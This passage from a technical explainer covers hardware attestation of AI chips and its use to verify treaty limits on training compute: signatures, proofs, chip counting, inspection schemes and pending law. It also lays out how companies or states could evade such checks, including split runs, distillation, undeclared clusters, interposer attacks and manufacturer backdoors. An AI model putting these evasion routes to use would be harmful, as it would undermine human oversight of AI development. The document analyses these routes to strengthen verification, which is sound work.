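| BLS | 128 | 96 bytes | Elliptic-curve pairings |
| LaBRADOR with Falcon | 128 | 60 KB | Lattices |
| Squirrel | 1,024 | 36 KB | Lattices |
| Chipmunk | 1,024 | 20 KB | Lattices |
| LeanSig | Varies | Tens of kilobytes | Hash functions |

LaBRADOR saves little space when combining 128 signatures, because separate signatures from the smaller version of Falcon take only 85 KB in total. With Chipmunk, ten groups of about 1,000 chips would need roughly 200 KB in total, compared with 46 MB for separate ML-DSA-87 signatures.

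Squirrel and Chipmunk are synchronised, which means each chip signs once per time step and its key lasts for a fixed number of steps. Hourly attestation would suit this well. But all the chips in a group have to sign the same message, so a chip with one different setting couldn't join. Each chip also has to keep a record of which steps it has used, as with LMS.

Lie and Marsh think LeanSig, which doesn't use lattices, comes closest to matching what BLS can do. Its individual signatures are 2 to 5 kilobytes, about the same size as ML-DSA's. All of these replacements are still research designs, so a manufacturer couldn't responsibly build one permanently into a chip yet.

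### Proving that every signature is valid

The chips could instead keep signing with ML-DSA. The company would then run a public program that checks the signatures on all 10,000 reports, and produce a succinct proof that the program accepted them. A succinct proof is much shorter than the computation it covers, and checking it is faster than rerunning the program. LaBRADOR is a proof system of this kind, so aggregate signatures and succinct proofs overlap.

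A proof can cover more than signatures. The program could also reject revoked certificates, old firmware and repeated chip identities, then output only "10,000 distinct chips passed". With a zero-knowledge proof, the inspector wouldn't learn the chips' identities, which would appeal to a company that keeps its hardware secret. The inspector would have to read the program carefully, because the proof wouldn't cover any check the program leaves out.

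Creating the proof takes much more computation than checking the signatures. An hourly interval leaves the company some time for this, but a live connection doesn't. The proof system also has to resist quantum computers. If it relies on pairings, a forger with a quantum computer could create a false proof without breaking any ML-DSA signatures.

### Earlier work on groups of devices

Many of these ideas come from research on swarms of cheap devices, such as sensors. SEDA (Scalable Embedded Device Attestation) was the first scheme for attesting a whole swarm. As *A Survey on Hardware Approaches for Remote Attestation in Network Infrastructures* (2020) explains, the devices form a tree. Each device checks the ones below it and passes a combined result to the one above, so the verifier receives a single result from the device at the top. Sharing the work lets a verifier assess a million devices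 in seconds, according to *SEDAT* (2021).

SEDA assumes that attackers can change a device's software but can't tamper with its hardware. *Toward a Secure and Scalable Attestation*, written by the designers of SEDA's successors, calls this assumption unrealistic. An attacker who takes over a device near the top of SEDA's tree can use it to vouch falsely for every device below it.

*SANA* (Sadeghi, Schunter and colleagues, 2016) removed the need to trust the devices that combine the results. Each device under test signs its own result, and the combining devices only merge the signatures, so a dishonest one can't turn a bad result into a good one. Anyone with the public keys can check the outcome. In a simulation, SANA attested a million devices in 2.5 seconds.

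SANA came with a claimed security proof, but Hofmeier and colleagues found that it depended on unstated assumptions about how the devices are set up. Without those assumptions, an attacker could give the verifier a false picture of the network. The protocol was secure once they added them, which suggests that a scheme for AI chips should get the same kind of formal analysis before anyone relies on it.

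Later designs dealt with other limits. *PADS* (2018) points out that SANA requires all devices to stay connected and puts a heavy load on weak ones. A scheme called DARPA has devices monitor one another for signs of physical tampering. *slimIoT* (2018) says that similar protection works only if at least one device remains uncompromised.

Some of these assumptions hold better in a data centre than in a field of sensors, because servers have fast, permanent connections and plenty of computing power. The million-device results also matter less there, since the servers can send every report directly.

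The assumptions about attackers do not hold here, however. A swarm's owner usually wants to find the compromised devices, whereas here the inspector suspects the owner. One company may control all 10,000 chips and have physical access to each of them, so having neighbouring chips check one another helps the inspector little. If a chip goes offline while someone fits an interposer, the company can say the chip was under repair. SANA's use of untrusted collectors is most worth keeping, because the company will probably collect the reports itself.

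### One bad chip

If one of 10,000 signatures is invalid, the aggregate signature fails without showing which chip is responsible. Someone who kept the separate signatures can find the bad one in about 14 rounds by combining each half of the group, seeing which half fails, and splitting that half again. Checking all 10,000 before combining them takes only seconds, so it's usually the better choice.

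The effect of a bad chip depends on what the company claimed. If it claimed that at least 9,900 chips ran approved firmware, it can drop the bad chip from the list and the claim is still true. If it claimed that a training run used only the approved program, dropping the chip doesn't help, because the chips in a training run repeatedly average their results and the bad chip's numbers have already affected the model.

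### Chips that join or fail

Large runs last for weeks and hardware fails during them, so a list of parts from the first day would soon be out of date. NVIDIA designed the Vera Rubin racks so that technicians can replace a switch tray during a job while software reroutes the traffic.

Sun and Evans want to be able to add components to a combined proof without attesting the whole system again. Suppose a technician replaces a failed tray of four GPUs. Only the four new GPUs, out of 10,000, have to answer a nonce. The company then replaces four reports in the Merkle tree, which takes at most 14 new hashes per report.

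The new GPUs shouldn't receive the job's encryption keys until their reports pass, and the remaining machines should replace any keys the removed GPUs held. The inspector also needs a log of every GPU that joins or leaves, because one that took part for only ten minutes could be missing from the final list. An updated tree mixes new reports with old ones, so the company still has to repeat the full round regularly.

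*ERASMUS* (2017) suggests that devices measure themselves on a schedule and store the results for a verifier to collect later. This could fill the gaps between rounds, but only for firmware and settings that a chip can measure again while running.

### Counting each chip once

To catch a chip that reports twice, the inspector has to compare chip identities. Comparing the reports' hashes won't work, because one chip can answer two nonces with two different reports. In Intel's published sample token, each GPU has a 48-digit identity number, which fits in 20 bytes. The identities of 10,000 GPUs take 200 KB, and sorting them puts any repeats side by side.

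The Merkle tree in Sun and Evans's paper makes repeated reports easy to miss. If a level has an odd number of hashes, their algorithm pairs the last one with itself, so reports A, B and C have the same root as A, B, C and C. Without the optional sorting step, a list of 10,000 reports has the same root as a list of 16,384 in which 6,384 are repeats. An inspector who opens only a sample might not notice the repeats. It would be safer to collect the full list of identities and use the sample to check that the list matches the reports.

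Aggregate signatures have a similar problem. If two groups include the same chip, adding their BLS signatures counts that chip twice. Lie and Marsh explain that blockchains avoid this by keeping lists of signers and removing repeats before merging.

It's harder to find a chip that appears on two different lists. A company could present the same 2,000 chips to an inspector at one site in the morning and relay their reports to another site in the afternoon. The two inspectors would use different nonces, so every report would be fresh. To catch this, the inspectors would have to compare chip identities across sites, and perhaps across companies. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) describes a proposed system that tracks the total computation used and protects against double counting. Such checks would still miss chips that the company left off every list.

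### Did the chips work on the same job?

Ten thousand valid reports with different identities could come from 10,000 unrelated jobs. On COCOON's network, for example, each GPU has its own virtual machine and keys, and works independently. The topology check on a Hopper server shows that the server's eight GPUs are connected, but it doesn't cover other servers.

The measured program on each server could put a job identifier in its CPU report, such as a hash of the training code, settings, starting weights and list of member servers. All 1,250 servers in the cluster should then report the same value. Each server could also accept encrypted connections only from servers whose reports it has checked, and include a hash of their public keys in its own next report. The inspector could use these reports to map the cluster and look for servers that no other server lists.

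Such a map would show which servers were connected, but an idle server can keep a connection open. To show that it contributed, each server could sign hashes of the data it sent and received at each step. The inspector would pick some steps at random and check that what one server sent matches what another received. For a stronger check, the inspector could rerun part of the computation from the recorded inputs.

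All of this depends on the software in the virtual machines and on the CPUs' attestation keys. *Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (Petrie and Aarne, 2025) proposes a separate processor in each accelerator's network connection, where it can observe the data going in and out. These processors would authenticate one another, so that many of them could support a single claim about a shared workload. The inspector would have to trust the new processor and the tamper-evident case around it, but not the inside of the accelerator. Petrie and Aarne think third parties may be able to build the processor by modifying the network card.

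## Could attestation verify rules on AI development?

Suppose a treaty limits how much computation anyone may use to train a model. Each country would want proof that the others were complying, but none would hand its companies' weights and training data to a rival. Attestation might provide that proof without revealing either. The chips would sign workload certificates stating that a model came from a particular training run, got a particular score on a safety test or produced a particular output. The certificates would contain hashes and totals, so an inspector could check compliance without learning much else. A government could use the same method to regulate domestic companies.

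### Shavit's proposal

Shavit (2023), in *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?*, described how this could work for large training runs:

1. At random moments, the chip's firmware pauses the chip, hashes the part of the model's weights in its memory and saves the hash. If the timing were predictable, the owner could swap in harmless weights just before each snapshot.
2. The owner keeps a transcript of every training run, with its data, settings and intermediate weights.
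3. An inspector examines a random sample of chips, reads the saved hashes and looks for signs of tampering.
4. For each hash, the owner has to produce a transcript that leads to those weights. The two sides check the transcript on computers they both trust, without revealing the data to the inspector.
5. Governments track new chips from the factory, so that nobody can build up a secret stock.

Attestation shows that a chip ran the logging firmware. Shavit thought this might be enough to deter most owners, but added the inspections because an owner with unlimited physical access can defeat a chip's attestation.

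The inspector needs to examine relatively few chips. Suppose a company owns 100,000 and keeps 4,000 of them on a forbidden run for 30 days after it has passed the limit. If each chip takes a snapshot every ten days on average, about 95% of the 4,000 will have saved at least one, so 3.8% of the company's chips hold evidence. The chance that n randomly chosen chips include none of these is 0.962ⁿ, so inspecting 60 chips gives a 90% chance of finding at least one. Shavit estimated that 232 inspectors would be enough to police runs of about 10²⁵ operations on ten million chips worldwide. The International Atomic Energy Agency had 280 inspectors in 2021.

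The fourth step was the least developed. A dishonest owner might invent a transcript that appears to lead to the right weights, and Shavit left the design of a secure check to future research. The firmware also can't easily distinguish AI training from other heavy computing, such as climate modelling, so some chips would have to be exempt from logging at first.

### Later designs

*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, July 2025) divides verification into four questions. Did a company do the work it declared? Did that work follow the rules? Did the company use its known chips for anything else? Does it have hidden chips?

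They proposed six layers of checks, based on security features in the AI chips, taps on the network, sensors that measure quantities such as power use, whistleblowers, interviews with staff, and national intelligence. An inspector could use workload certificates, which belong to the first layer, to answer the first three questions. To answer the third, the inspector has to know that no certificate is missing. A chip could keep a counter that can only increase, add one for each certificate it signs, and report the count with the inspector's nonce.

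Baker and colleagues think AI chips could give the clearest view of what code ran, but they don't trust current chips to do it. They expect that, without a major effort, AI chips will have unfixable flaws that let owners bypass the checks.

In *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute*, Petrie, Aarne and colleagues (2025) propose moving the job to a second "guarantee processor" that sits between the AI chip and everything outside it. A tamper-proof enclosure protects them both. The processor in the network connection, which could link many chips to one workload, is a version of this design. Guarantee processors could combine their records and sign a claim that a model took less than some amount of computation to train, without revealing the exact amount. They could also sign claims about test results, training methods and a chip's rough location. Petrie and colleagues are confident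 that some version is feasible but say early ones may have to compromise on security.

Two surveys from 2026, both by Samar Ansari of the University of Chester, rate how ready such methods are. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, from April, rated ordinary commercial attestation as "near-term". It judged that attestation able to withstand attacks by a state still needed research and development, as did proofs of training, guarantee processors and tamper-resistant counters for a chip's operations. The H100 already counts its operations, but the counters are meant for debugging and firmware can access them. The survey cites an estimate that secure versions would take 18 months to four years to develop and another four years to become widespread.

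The April survey is cautious partly because confidential computing didn't work across several GPUs at once. NVIDIA's systems now support this, but training runs with thousands of GPUs remain a problem.

The September survey, *Beyond Training*, covers models in use. It gives a fairly optimistic assessment of attesting that a model ran inside a TEE, but estimates that a hardware certificate for every output is roughly five to ten years away. It found none of its 20 mechanisms adequate against a state that has advanced capabilities and runs the model itself.

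| Source | What attestation could support | How ready it is |
|---|---|---|
| Shavit | Claims about a run's computation, data, settings and test scores | A broad design, with transcript checks unsolved |
| Baker and colleagues | How models and outputs were made, test results, and no other large use of known chips | Current chips are probably too insecure |
| Petrie and colleagues | Total computation, training methods, test results and location | Some version is feasible, but early ones may be less secure |
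| *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* | Properties of a workload, such as its total computation | Needs research and development if the owner is a serious adversary |
| *Beyond Training* | That a particular model produced an output | Near-term for TEE attestation, but much later for a certificate on each output |

### A limit on training computation

Suppose the treaty's limit is 10²⁵ operations per model, and a company says it trained a model on 3,000 GPUs in 30 days. The servers sign certificates that contain hashes of the training code, the settings, the starting weights and the final weights, and the number of hours each GPU ran.

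If a GPU can do at most 10¹⁵ operations a second, 3,000 of them can do at most 7.8 × 10²⁴ in 30 days. The inspector can therefore tell that the run stayed under the limit without trusting a counter inside the chip or seeing any data. For 10,000 GPUs, the maximum would be 2.6 × 10²⁵, which is above the limit, so the inspector would need a reliable count of the operations each chip actually did.

The company could try to evade the limit by stopping at 9 × 10²⁴ operations, saving the weights, and starting a "new" run from them. Both certificates would be accurate and both runs would be under the limit, so the inspector has to add up the operations in every run in the model's history. The inspector can use the hashes to trace that history only if each run is required to start either from random weights, generated in a way the inspector can check, or from the final weights of another certified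 run. Without that rule, the company could change one weight between runs and the hashes would no longer match.

It could also split the work between several cloud providers. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* cites a calculation that the training of BLOOM, an open language model, could have been divided into 58 pieces of 10²² operations each. An inspector who sees only one provider's certificates can't add up the pieces. Shavit proposed inspecting all the world's chip owners as if they were one, which takes many more inspections and is realistic only for the largest training runs.

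Another way to get around the limit is distillation, in which a small model learns from a larger one's answers. The small model's certificates could accurately record very little computation, because most of the computation went into the larger model. The rule's writers have to decide whether the larger model's computation counts toward the small model's limit.

If the company withholds a certificate, some of its GPU-hours will be unaccounted for. For example, 10,000 GPUs provide 7.2 million GPU-hours in 30 days. If the declared run accounts for 2.16 million, the company has to explain the other 5.04 million. It might describe them as weather simulations. Baker and colleagues warn that a program could disguise model weights as harmless-looking output, so a person or trusted software has to examine the code behind each certificate.

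### Chips that nobody declared

This arithmetic leaves out chips the inspector doesn't know about. Koopmanschap and Barten (2026), in *How to Catch a GPU*, compared eight proposals for international agreements and concluded that as the computation limit gets lower, finding hidden chips fails first. With a lower limit, inspectors have to look for smaller data centres, which are harder to tell from ordinary buildings, and they have more buildings to check.

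Epoch AI, a research institute, traced 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million leading AI chips to the companies that own them. Many of the rest probably belong to ordinary small companies, but hundreds of thousands or more have no known owner. The facilities Epoch identified hold only 15% of the total, though it searched only for large ones.

Satellites reliably detect data centres above about 10 megawatts, which is enough power for roughly 10,000 H100s. A cluster just below that size could escape detection and, running at 40% of its top speed, reach the limit of 10²⁵ operations in about 29 days.

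Undeclared chips could also help with a declared run, which would make the certified total too low. Baker and colleagues suggest that chips check one another's certificates before working together. Tracking new chips from the factory is fairly practical while so few companies can make advanced chips. It would prevent most future hidden clusters, but it would not cover chips already sold.

### When the owner is the adversary

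An inspector may face a government that owns the building and the chips, employs its own hardware experts and has years to work on the chips.

*Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* distinguishes three kinds of adversary. Companies that want to avoid rules would mostly look for flaws in firmware and software. Well-funded groups could also measure a chip's power use or disturb its voltage. States could cut chips open and edit their circuits, but the survey describes doing this to thousands of chips as implausible. A greater concern in the survey is that a state could put a backdoor into the design or the factory, which would affect every chip made from that design or in that factory.

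That seems too optimistic about physical attacks. The TEE.fail attack was cheap and didn't damage the processor, so a state could probably repeat it on thousands of servers. The state would need far fewer stolen keys if the inspector didn't check the reports against a list of chips.

The manufacturer may be an adversary too. If the United States and China agreed to limit training and both used NVIDIA's chips, every certificate would lead back to the root key of an American company. China might fear that the US government could order NVIDIA to certify chips that don't exist, or to sign firmware that reports false totals for American laboratories. The US would have the same worry about certificates from Huawei's chips. A manufacturer could also understate a chip's speed, which would invalidate the calculation that 3,000 GPUs would be safely under the limit.

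Baker and colleagues suggest several ways to reduce this dependence. The two sides could revoke the manufacturer's authority to approve firmware and give it to a body they both accept. They could work out the reference values together by simulating a correct startup on hardware that both trust. They could also take a random sample of chips apart, layer by layer, and compare them under a microscope with the published design. This inspection would be slow and expensive, and manufacturers would have to reveal designs they now keep secret.

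### Tamper evidence and independent checks

Proponents don't think the chips have to be impossible to break into. Petrie and Aarne argue that to verify what a chip has already done, it is enough if tampering with many devices leaves marks that an inspector would find. A promise about future use needs stronger protection, because a state that has decided to abandon the treaty won't mind leaving marks. The enclosure would have to destroy the keys and disable the chip when someone breaks in.

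Shavit expected most physical attacks to damage the chip visibly. The interposers in TEE.fail and DDRop can be used without marking the AI chip, so a seal around the GPU alone would not reveal them. The seal would have to cover the whole server, or at least the CPU and its memory as well.

Petrie and colleagues want the guarantee processor's whole design to be open to inspection so that rivals can trust it. A group of states could share control of its rules, which would prevent any single government or company from changing them. This deals with the problem of a single root key better than any of NVIDIA's current arrangements, but all the states would still need to monitor the factory.

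Separate monitoring devices avoid some of these problems because the inspector's side can help design them, and some could be fitted to chips already in use. A network tap, for example, could record the data passing between servers. But at 100 gigabytes a second, a one-terabyte drive would fill in ten seconds, so the tap could keep only samples. If the servers use confidential computing, the tap also can't read the encrypted traffic unless the owner shares the keys.

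*Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026) takes a related approach, monitoring everything that enters and leaves a cluster. It doesn't require a processor that both sides trust, and it doesn't try to find undeclared chips.

A developer that breaks the rules may find the people involved the hardest thing to control. OpenAI's paper on GPT-4 named 287 contributors and Google's paper on Gemini named 1,254, and any of them might talk to an inspector. Whistleblowing will become a weaker safeguard as AI does more of the work.

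The case for several layers is that a cheat has to defeat all of them. If three independent layers each had a 50% chance of missing a violation, all three would miss it 12.5% of the time. But Baker and colleagues point out that a cheat will choose the question with the weakest checks. For now, that is probably the question about hidden chips, which workload certificates do almost nothing to answer.

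### Secrecy, control and cost

Certificates hide the weights, but someone still has to check the transcripts and the code behind them. They could do this inside a TEE or on a jointly guarded cluster, but a company would have to be confident that neither leaks. Data centre locations are also sensitive, because an enemy could use them to choose targets. Baker and colleagues note, however, that the United States and the Soviet Union told each other where their nuclear bases were.

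Critics worry most about hardware that can enforce rules as well as report on them. A chip that stops working without a fresh licence gives whoever issues licences power over its owner. Security updates can have the same effect. In the design from Petrie and colleagues, a chip could be required to install new firmware every three months or so or stop working. Requiring several states to approve each restriction would reduce the risk of abuse, but countries outside that group would still depend on it.

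Certificates don't require any of this. As with measured boot, a chip can report a forbidden training run without being able to stop it. Keeping reporting separate from blocking would remove one of the strongest objections, but it would leave enforcement to governments.

The cost depends mostly on whether existing chips can stay in use. Baker and colleagues calculate that replacing four million H100s at $30,000 each would cost $120 billion. For new hardware, Petrie and Aarne guess that buyers might accept a price increase of 1–2% ordinarily, 5% if regulations required it and 20% with strong political support. They estimate that new accelerators with a built-in guarantee processor would take 3.7 to 7.9 years to displace older chips from the most advanced AI development. Processors added to existing hardware could be deployed faster but would be easier to tamper with.

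### What the law requires

As of early December 2026, no law, pending bill or international agreement appears to require workload attestation. The EU's AI Act places extra duties on developers of models trained with more than 10²⁵ operations, but it relies on the developers' own figures, according to *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*. A US order that required companies to report large training runs was revoked in January 2025. *Beyond Training* points out that neither the Act nor the order set a threshold for the computation a model uses after training.

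The Chip Security Act, a US bill meant to stop smuggling to China, is sometimes mentioned in the same discussions, but it concerns where chips are and wouldn't show what they run. A House Rules Committee draft from July 2025 would allow audits at the buyer's site, certifications by American companies, location checks over the network, or other methods that the Commerce Department approves. In a location check, a chip answers a message from a trusted server. Signals can't travel faster than light, so a reply within one millisecond means the chip is at most 150 kilometres from the server. If someone steals the key that signs the replies, another device could answer in the chip's place.

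The House Foreign Affairs Committee passed the Chip Security Act in March 2026, a week after prosecutors charged a co-founder of the server maker Super Micro with diverting NVIDIA chips to China (Bloomberg Government, *Chip Security Bill Advances in House After Super Micro Case*, 2026). By November, Congress was negotiating whether to include it in the annual defence bill, and the final text was due in December (Rehman, *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act*, 2026).

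The semiconductor industry's trade group called the Chip Security Act's tracking requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". But according to Representative Bill Foster, a co-sponsor, NVIDIA's staff had privately said they could do the tracking (Newsroom America, *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts*, 2026). NVIDIA has campaigned against backdoors, kill switches and spyware in its chips. CAIS Action Fund responds in *The Chip Security Act* that the bill doesn't require any mechanism that could hinder a chip's operation, such as a kill switch.

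Rehman objects that the bill calls for "periodic" audits but doesn't require them to be random or at short notice, so a company could move chips before the auditors arrive. The same weakness would undermine Shavit's inspections, which work only if the owner can't predict which chips the inspector will choose. The law could still help a future treaty if its checks worked, because they would make it harder to build a hidden cluster abroad. But it covers only exported chips, so other countries would learn nothing from it about the chips that American companies use at home.
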